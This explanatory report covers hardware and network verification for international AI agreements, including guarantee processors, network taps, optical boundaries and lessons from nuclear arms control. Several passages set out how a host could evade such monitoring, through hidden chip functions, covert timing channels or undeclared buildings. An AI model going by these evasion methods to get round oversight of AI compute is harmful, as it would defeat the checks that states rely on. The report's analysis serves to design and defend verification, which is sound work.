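The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report. It might block a chip whose location cannot be verified, or halt the training of a model that scores too high on a capability test. The chip's owner or a group of states could set the rules. The processor might also block the chip unless it received an update about every three months. This would help the parties fix security flaws, but whoever issued the updates could shut down a rival's data centres by withholding them.

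This design requires more trust than the others discussed here because both sides have to rely on the same processor. Petrie and colleagues would publish the entire design and let all parties monitor the supply chain, but each side would still have to trust that the factory had built the published design. The monitoring party would also have to trust that the enclosure could resist tampering by a state that held it for years.

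In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the proposed hardware was technically feasible, but it was still a research programme. They expected early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. One building block, confidential computing, was already on sale. It uses hardware to encrypt data while a chip works on it, but it did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips.

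Location reporting is much further along. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will make it mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The US Commerce Department uses the records in its audits.

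In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would as drafted require advanced chips to be tracked through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips themselves. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

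Nvidia did not confirm this, but the spread of Fleet Intelligence makes the association's doubts less convincing, at least where the chip's owner cooperates. A treaty module would have to work against an owner with the resources of a state.

### Sensors on the cables and the power supply

A host might more readily accept equipment that stays outside the chips, such as a network tap, which copies the traffic on a data centre's cables. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes a design in which the tap hashes everything entering and leaving the host's servers and sends only the hashes to the monitoring party.

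When the monitoring party picks a job to check, a copy of the host's system repeats it in an isolated facility. If the inputs do not match the earlier hashes, or the repeated output differs from the declared one, the host has to explain the discrepancy. Since the host could have rigged the copy too, the monitoring party also repeats the job on its own machine. Its results need not match exactly, because different hardware can round numbers differently.

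Power sensors reveal much less. If 10,000 chips draw 700 watts each, they use 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a host that had declared them idle would struggle to explain the load. But power readings don't give an exact count of operations, and inspectors would have trouble using them to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Very detailed readings can also leak information about a calculation, so a host might agree to share only averages.

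Power meters and network taps are ordinary commercial products, but as treaty equipment they are still proposals. Because the tap handles the host's data, the host has to worry that it will send out more than hashes, and the monitoring party that it will hash false data.

### A boundary made of glass

Cankaya and four colleagues tried to design a tap that would not require both sides to trust the same processor. They start with passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide the light from one fibre between two others. A splitter has no transistors or software, and it is fairly easy to inspect because glass is transparent. The design also uses optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction.

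In the simplest arrangement, all traffic to and from the data centre passes through one point, where a splitter sends a copy to a processor that the monitoring party controls. This processor computes the hashes. A second splitter gives the host a copy of the processor's output. The host computes the same hashes on its own equipment, so it can see at once if a message contains anything besides the hashes. The isolators prevent the host from tampering with the monitoring party's copy.

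A data centre's ordinary traffic can also carry hidden messages, as a signature can. Cankaya cites an estimate that the timing of packets on a one-gigabit link could secretly carry up to 81,913 bits a second, or almost 900 megabytes a day. The design therefore includes a device that holds packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds, then sends them on in their original order at full speed. The device also overwrites spare packet fields with fixed values such as zeros.

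Some fields have to be unpredictable, or an attacker could hijack a connection. The two sides generate these values together, using commitments much as Desmedt's signature does. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other its hash. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them. If the host picked 1011 and the monitoring party 0110, the combined value would be 1101, with a 1 wherever the two numbers differ. In practice the numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from the hashes. Both sides then check that the device used the agreed values.

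The volume of data looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips might exchange 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with their users. At 250 bytes per token, that is 400 gigabits a second, and a single device costing a few thousand dollars can already process twice as much.

This boundary can prevent secret results from leaving the data centre, but not secret work inside it. Cankaya acknowledges that a user's prompt could carry hidden instructions, because a device that rewrote prompts might change their meaning. A host could therefore start a forbidden calculation but would have trouble getting the answer out, though a very short answer might get through. Inspectors would also have to watch the building, because one undeclared cable would bypass the system.

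All the components exist, but the team had tested the combination only in simulation. The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Input | Output | What the parties have to trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Data and instructions passing in and out of the chip, part of its internal state | Signed statements about location, computing or workloads | Both trust one processor, its factory and its enclosure | Research proposal; simpler location reporting in commercial use |
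| Network tap with repeated jobs | Data-centre traffic | Hashes, then a comparison for chosen jobs | Both trust the tap and the guarding of the cables | Parts on sale; a proposal as treaty equipment |
| Power sensor | Electricity the chips draw | Power use over time | Both trust the meter and the wiring | Parts on sale; a proposal as treaty equipment |
| Cankaya's optical boundary | Data-centre traffic | Hashes that both sides have checked | Each trusts its own processors; both trust the glass parts and the guarding of the building | Tested in simulation |

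### Why a hidden function can escape inspection

The optical boundary is worth the added complexity only if a chip is much harder to check than glass or a camera. Inspectors can look for the window that a hidden camera would need and test a lens on a calibration target, but an extra function in a chip can use the chip's existing power supply, memory and connections.

An advanced AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors or more, far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Specialists can remove its layers one by one and photograph them with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. They then have to assume that the chips in the data centre match the ones they destroyed. If 300 chips chosen at random from a large batch all pass, however, the parties can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch differ.

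But that calculation assumes the examination would reveal any alteration. Cankaya cites research in which a change during manufacture altered a chip's behaviour without adding circuits or changing the layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

Testing a working chip can miss a hidden function that stays inactive until a particular signal arrives. If the signal were a single 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A function that waited for a certain date or a sequence of events could escape even that test. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for flaws, but they still have to trust the software and factories that turn the design into a chip.

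A hidden function that steals data is easier to counter than one that miscounts operations or shuts the chip down at a set time. Stolen data has to be sent somewhere, and equipment outside the chip can watch the cables or block radio signals. The other functions need no outside connection.

### China's questions about the H20

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how hard it is to settle a suspicion that a chip contains a backdoor. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American export controls, and the US government had lifted a block on its sale to China only about two weeks earlier.

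The regulator said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) interpreted this as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

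Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued against adding such features, saying they would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia did not object to optional software that customers control, such as a tool that lets owners wipe a lost phone remotely.

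The Chinese accusation reportedly rested on what American experts had said about Nvidia's technology in general, not on an examination of an H20, so the evidence for it was weak. But Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, and some doubt would have remained even if an independent laboratory had found nothing.

Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some foreign customers is consistent with its denial of backdoors, because those customers know about the tool. But the decision weakens the company's argument that such tools are optional and under the customer's control. The strictest version of the design by Petrie and colleagues would go further, with openly declared location checks and a way to stop the chip. China might accept such functions if it shared control over them, but it would still have to rule out undeclared ones.

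### Electronics that measure a warhead

Inspectors of nuclear warheads also have to work with secret data and with electronics that the other side may have rigged. A detector next to a warhead can record gamma rays and neutrons that show whether the warhead contains plutonium, but the full readings would also reveal details of its design. Specialists therefore developed the information barrier, a box that compares the readings with agreed thresholds and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

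The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted a device to check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov later built one with American support and demonstrated it in June 2009. Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, in which engineers from both countries, one nuclear-armed and the other not, designed the device together.

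The monitoring party worries that the box might show green whatever it measures. It would like to take the box apart after a measurement, but the host will not release the box because its memory might contain warhead secrets. A host would be just as reluctant to release a module that had handled its AI models. One proposal is to make several identical boxes and let the monitoring party choose at random which to use and which to take home unused to inspect.

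In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Inspectors can examine such a chip far more thoroughly than a modern one, and a chip made decades ago is unlikely to contain a function meant to cheat a warhead inspection. But a 6502 is much too slow to keep up with data-centre traffic.

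Some supporters of AI treaties say that Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip that both could trust. Cankaya claims more broadly that researchers tried and failed for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear verification. Cankaya also quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities.

The claim about Washington and Moscow appears to be right where the data are secret, because no treaty between them has used an information barrier to inspect warheads, but it is wrong if it means they never relied on electronics together. American inspectors X-rayed missile containers leaving a factory at Votkinsk. Under the START treaties, inspectors could use neutron counters to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were not warheads. The United States also approved Russia's digital Open Skies cameras. In all these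 cases, a rigged device could have revealed much less than one that measured a warhead in full.

The missing agreement is also poor evidence that a trusted device is impossible. The two governments never concluded a treaty requiring them to measure each other's warheads this way, so neither had to decide whether an information barrier was good enough.

### What a software proof can establish

The software in a module has become much easier to check. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, but a proof can cover every input within its stated limits. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies each logical step, so people do not have to read the whole argument. Such proofs used to take experts years to write.

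Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with another company, Theorem, in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of a built-in check.

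The proofs apply to compiled code, the instructions that the processor receives. An error in the compiler, which translates a programmer's text into those instructions, therefore cannot undermine the proofs. But they assume a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, and most people run these libraries on other processors.

A week later, Leip announced a proof for x86, a family of processors common in personal computers and servers (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). The proof covers a small program from when the operating system launches it until it exits. x86 code is harder to verify than RISC-V code because it is more complicated. For example, one routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the chosen x86 processor, against 14 in a simple RISC-V version. The project had started only in mid-September.

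For an AI verification module, the parties would want proof that the software never sends out more than the agreed report. Proof that it never crashes would not be enough, because a program can leak a company's AI model without crashing. The software for a simple module could be short, so such a proof looks achievable. The host's experts could then run the proof checker on their own computers instead of taking the builder's word. They would still need to check exactly what the proof covers, because it might leave out a kind of leak that matters to them.

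Such a proof covers a model of the processor, not the physical chip. Leip's assumptions include that the processor matches one specific CPU and that nothing outside interferes with the program. If the model has an instruction that adds two numbers, for example, the proof assumes that the chip always adds them correctly and does nothing else. If the chip also copies one of the numbers to a hidden memory, the proof is still valid, but the host's secret is no longer safe.

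Engineers can extend the proof to the circuit design by showing that the design behaves as the model requires. But the factory could still build a different circuit, and the parties would again have to look for the difference with a microscope.

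## Which lessons carry over to AI verification modules, and which do not

Much of what made the two treaties' monitoring equipment acceptable did not depend on understanding every part of it, although neither treaty's inspectors had to search a chip for circuits that its design did not show. Several research groups have looked to arms control for methods that might work on AI.

### What researchers have drawn from arms control

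*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews nuclear non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail. For example, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings.

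Baker concluded that hardware-based checks on large AI training runs could face problems no worse than those states had already managed, but only after two preparations. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to verify chips without exposing secrets, and states would have to set up an early, incomplete system that they could strengthen later, as they did with nuclear inspections. Much of the difficulty is in the engineering, so this optimism is heavily qualified. Baker also saw no obvious precedent in nuclear arms control for checking hardware and software. The digital Open Skies cameras and the test-ban signing devices are closer precedents, but Baker did not examine Open Skies and described the test-ban network only briefly.

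*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and a Soviet weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, begun in 1973, came to light only after a scientist defected in 1989. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more openness about AI if they consider it more dangerous.

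A weapon's danger may not be enough to secure strict verification, according to *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues. The paper scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions. Open Skies scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. The highest scores went to agreements such as START I, at 58.69, which the paper attributes to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same reasons and the same ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose. They also measure how demanding the rules were rather than how well they worked, and Open Skies lost its two largest members despite its above-average score.

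Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more parties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, and institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, also found that the number of parties was the best predictor of who inspects. These patterns show what states chose, which did not always work. All three Uppsala University studies came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so they are best read as exploratory.

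The studies compare whole treaties, but a designer of AI verification modules needs to know which features of the equipment and its certification would still work. The conclusions below are inferences from the record of the two treaties, except where a source is cited.

### Limits on something anyone can measure

Open Skies limited the sharpness of pictures, which any party could measure without understanding the camera.

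An AI module could have a similar limit on what it sends, for example one report of 1,000 bytes a day, at a fixed time and in a fixed format. The host can check this with its own equipment, whatever is inside the module. A limit that low makes stealing a large AI model impractical. Copying a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take a billion days, or about 2.7 million years, even if every report consisted entirely of stolen weights.

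Some secrets are much shorter, however. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so a single report could hold 31 of them. The host would have to keep such keys away from the module and insist on a report format in which it can check every field. With those precautions, the lesson should carry over well to the host's fear of leaks. The lesson does not help the monitoring party, because a short report can still be false.

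### Certification open to every party

The makers of leading AI chips have far more to lose from open inspection than the owner of an Open Skies camera, who could show it to dozens of foreign experts at little risk. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist any inspection of design and production that might reveal trade secrets. Open certification therefore suits a module that is separate from the AI chip and simple enough for its makers to publish everything about it.

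Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival states could build AI verification modules together, as American and Soviet teams did with equipment for nuclear verification. As an alternative, they suggest that the parties could develop the modules in public and pay outsiders who find flaws. They argue that public testing could find problems that even the largest governments would miss.

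Publishing the design could also help an attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. Such a state could find a flaw in the published design and keep quiet about it, since the flaw might be worth far more to it than any reward for reporting it. But the same state would have a good chance of stealing a secret design, and the other parties' experts would then have had no chance to find the flaw first. On balance, openness still looks like the better choice.

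### Inspection again at each use

A host can inspect an Open Skies aircraft before every flight because each visit has a clear beginning and involves only one aircraft. A verification module would run for years beside thousands of others. The nearest equivalents to a pre-flight inspection are checks at installation, after any maintenance, and at random times in between.

*Summary* (2026), by the Californian research institute MIRI, argues that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology. Harack and colleagues think that frequent full inspections of millions of chips are infeasible, but that a reasonable number of inspectors could handle first inspections, rechecks and random visits.

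Between visits, a module could answer a coded question every few seconds, which would leave little time to remove and alter it. But AI chips often break down, so Harack and colleagues warn that a missing answer is not reliable evidence of tampering. The test-ban network had the same problem when Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019. It would be sensible to treat any module that stops answering as uncertified until someone has examined it.

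Hosts might object that inspectors would spy or interrupt valuable work. Harack and colleagues reply that a person walking through a data centre sees mainly the layout, machines and cables, which the inspector is there to see. Baker roughly estimated the cost of interruptions, assuming that examining one chip would put 100 out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, the interruptions would cost about 0.006% of that output, compared with an estimated 0.002% for nuclear inspections.

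Repeated inspection should carry over as a defence against later tampering, but it is much less useful against a hidden function that was already in the module when it left the factory.

### Messages the host can read

The operator of a test-ban station can read everything the station sends, and the readings rarely reveal anything the host needs to protect. A module's report could meet both conditions if it contained only agreed totals and hashes. The host would recalculate each value on its own equipment and forward the report if the values matched. If the host withheld a report, the monitoring party would notice that it was missing.

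A host that can read every message could also read the monitoring party's requests. If it learned in advance which jobs the monitoring party wanted to repeat, it could record those honestly and falsify the rest. To prevent this, the host hands over hashes of all its records before the monitoring party chooses some at random. The host can still read the request, but any record it changes will no longer match its hash. Harack and colleagues point out that the host then has to reveal only a very small part of its data to support claims about all of it.

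The parties would still have to close any subliminal channel in the module's signatures, but ways to do that exist, so this lesson should carry over almost unchanged.

### Each side trusting only its own part

In Simmons's chain of signing boxes, each party has to trust only the box it built. The chain is a weaker precedent than the others because the test-ban network ended up using a single signing device at each sensor. But the approach may suit AI verification better than it suited seismic stations, where the data were not secret and the host could own the equipment.

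*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to all the cables leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Petrie and colleagues instead propose one module that both sides trust. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online forum post, says mutually trusted chips are probably unworkable but notes that adversaries can agree to physical inspections. The history of the two treaties supports that view, though it does not prove that a shared chip is impossible.

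The parties cannot divide everything between them. Even in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, they share the glass splitters and the building. Harack and colleagues warn that hidden connections are becoming harder to rule out, because transmitters keep shrinking and a small drone could carry one in. But inspectors can search a building repeatedly without destroying it, which they can't do with an advanced chip. The lesson should carry over to traffic in and out of a data centre, but it does not carry over to a counter built into the AI chip, because everyone has to rely on the factory that made the chip.

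### One certified example for each type

Open Skies experts examined one aircraft and accepted others of the same type. This was reasonable because owners had only a few aircraft and the host could inspect whichever one arrived. Examining one AI module gives much weaker evidence about the others, because the factory may have altered part of a batch, and Harack and colleagues report that there is no known way to prove two advanced chips identical.

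The parties could instead test a random sample of the modules already installed. The same formula applies as for repeated jobs. If 1% of a very large batch is altered and the test always detects the alteration, the chance that 300 checks find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If all 300 modules pass, the parties can therefore have 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the batch is altered.

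Rarer alterations require much larger samples:

| Share of modules altered | Chance that 300 checks find none | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 149 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 29,956 |

The host of an Open Skies flight can inspect every aircraft before it flies, so it does not have to rely on a random sample. If an owner altered one of its five aircraft, an expert who examined one at random would miss it four times out of five. Ten inspectors may spend eight hours on an aircraft. At that rate, they would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, to inspect 10,000 modules. A sample of 300 would take them 300 days, and several teams could share the work.

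Inspectors can also build confidence through smaller samples. If they checked 100 modules a month, chosen afresh each time, three clean months would give about the same confidence as one clean sample of 300, provided nobody altered or repaired modules in between.

The calculation depends on how reliably the test detects alterations. If it detects only half of the altered modules it checks, the chance that 300 checks miss an alteration present in 1% of modules rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%, and the inspectors need 598 checks for the same confidence. If the test can't detect the alteration at all, no sample is large enough.

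Inspectors also need a complete list to draw from. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and rated the feasibility of hardware inventories as low for now, because no central body exists to demand them. Labelling the modules may be easier. Harack and colleagues mention glitter set in adhesive, whose random pattern an inspector can photograph and compare at the next visit.

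Baker estimated that if a serious violation required 10,000 to 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion worldwide, inspectors would have to sample 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. But this calculation can't determine the right level of confidence. In 1963 Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a full test ban needed, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

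The most serious objection, from Harack and colleagues, is that sampling is hopeless if one altered chip is enough to do harm. In a data centre with 10,000 modules, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including that one. This matters more to the host than to the monitoring party, because one leaking module inside a group of AI chips might expose a whole model, while one rigged counter hides little computing. The host should therefore rely on limits and barriers outside the modules, and the parties can use sampling mainly to check that the counts have not been falsified.

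### Equipment that every party can buy

Open Skies allowed only sensors that every party could buy, so a suspicious host could take the same model apart at home. This works only if a supplier will sell to every party. But the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of those chips, and American export controls restrict sales to China.

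The parties could apply the rule only to the module, not to the AI chip, and build the module from older chips that factories in several countries produce. According to Harack and colleagues, specialists can reliably image chips with a single layer and much larger components, though such chips are slower. An older processor could record power use, for example, but could not hash a large data centre's traffic. Each side could use its own fast processor for hashing, as in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, so no side would have to buy a rival's.

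Commercial products can disappear from the market, as Open Skies film and the test-ban network's preferred signing device did. So an AI agreement should specify what a module must do and let several products qualify, as the test-ban standard does.

### Data that every party can share

Both treaties let every party see the data, but a host cannot share its model's weights or its users' conversations in the same way. Wan and colleagues also expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to arrange than reporting requirements.

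The parties could still share hashes and signed totals with everyone and keep the underlying data in a closed facility. Harack and colleagues propose running the agreed tests in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. The host's computers would encrypt the data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side could decrypt it alone. After the tests, the monitoring party would release its key to the host.

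This arrangement gives the monitoring party some control over a model that may have been very expensive to train. Harack and colleagues see the possible delay as useful pressure on a host whose records are inconsistent. A host could equally see it as blackmail, so it would probably want a deadline and an agreed list of reasons for withholding the key.

Other states would also lose the ability to check the evidence themselves. A government that doubts the Vienna data centre's analysis of a tremor can study the seismic record, but with AI verification it would see only whether a model had passed or failed. It could help certify the facility and watch the random selection of records, which would give it some protection. It would still have to trust the procedure, so this lesson carries over in a much weaker form.

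### Approval by consensus

Open Skies decisions required consensus, so no party could have equipment imposed on it. The move to digital cameras took eight years, which was tolerable because cameras changed slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an eight-year approval for AI verification equipment would span 4 to 16 cycles.

Wasil and colleagues found that requiring consensus can cause gridlock. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, Russia impeded updates to the control lists, and other members adopted their own controls outside the group. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Baker notes that changes to IAEA inspections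 made by majority vote came years sooner than changes that national legislatures had to ratify.

States in an AI agreement could adopt the basic standard by consensus and let a professional staff certify each new module against it, as the PTS does for test-ban stations. A state that objected would have to give a technical reason by a deadline. Such a staff may be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

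The United States and China might refuse to let any outside body decide what goes into their data centres. One compromise would let a host reject a new module but require it to keep the approved one running. A veto could then delay improvements without ending the monitoring. If the agreement had only two parties, it would be hard to avoid requiring both to consent, and deadlines and written reasons would matter even more.

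### A good test result as evidence of honesty

Open Skies parties could expect a film camera to perform over an airfield as it had over the calibration target, because a lens and film do not react to the date or the place. Digital cameras weakened that assumption, and it would not hold at all for an AI module, because its chip could contain a hidden function that makes the module behave differently in use than it did in testing.

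Sampling can show that the modules are alike, but it does not solve this problem. If the designer put the same hidden function into every module, all 300 in the sample would behave correctly and the inspectors would not detect it.

The best argument for testing is that the parties can make the tests hard to recognise. If the monitoring party chooses which jobs to repeat after the module has reported on them, the module cannot be designed to report correctly only on those jobs. This works against frequent misreporting but poorly against a rare act. If a module misreports one job in a million, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding a false report. A command that shuts down the chips might be sent only once, in a crisis, when it would be too late to learn from the result.

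A module could also send a signed statement of the software it is running, a method called remote attestation. But Harack and colleagues stress that this depends on the hardware and its secret key being intact, which is itself in doubt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using remote attestation to verify the work of AI chips still requires research and development.

A good result on a performance test shows that a module can report correctly, which is worth knowing before anyone installs 10,000 of them, but it probably doesn't show that the module will keep reporting correctly. To check that, the parties need evidence that does not pass through the same chip, such as an independent power reading or a copy of the network traffic.

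### Overlapping sensors outside the host's control

The test-ban network can expose a false record because an explosion shakes the ground in several countries. A computation uses electricity and produces heat, but according to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power readings from inside a data centre do not yet reliably show what is being computed.

Outside observers have a better chance of finding the data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers among the methods that need little or no help from the host. It also describes how a host might evade them by putting the data centre underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or building next to a power plant so that the electricity use attracts less attention.

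Supporters of layered verification would reply that no single sensor has to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers, including features on the chips, network taps, analogue sensors and checks involving personnel. Krawec likewise attributes the IAEA's success to its practice of comparing states' declarations with inspection results and outside information.

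The value of such layers depends on how independently they fail. If three layers each miss 20% of violations and their failures are unrelated, all three together miss only 0.8%, but if one trick defeats all three, the figure stays at 20%. A host that moves forbidden work to an undeclared building evades the chip features, the taps and the power meters all at once. Test-ban stations in other countries avoid this weakness because the host cannot reach them.

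Baker lists at least five layers of defence against AI chips at secret sites, including evidence from factories, suppliers and satellites as well as inspections, but only three against tampering with chips at declared sites: inspections, cameras and human sources. Inspections and cameras require the host's permission to enter the building, and the host can try to silence human sources.
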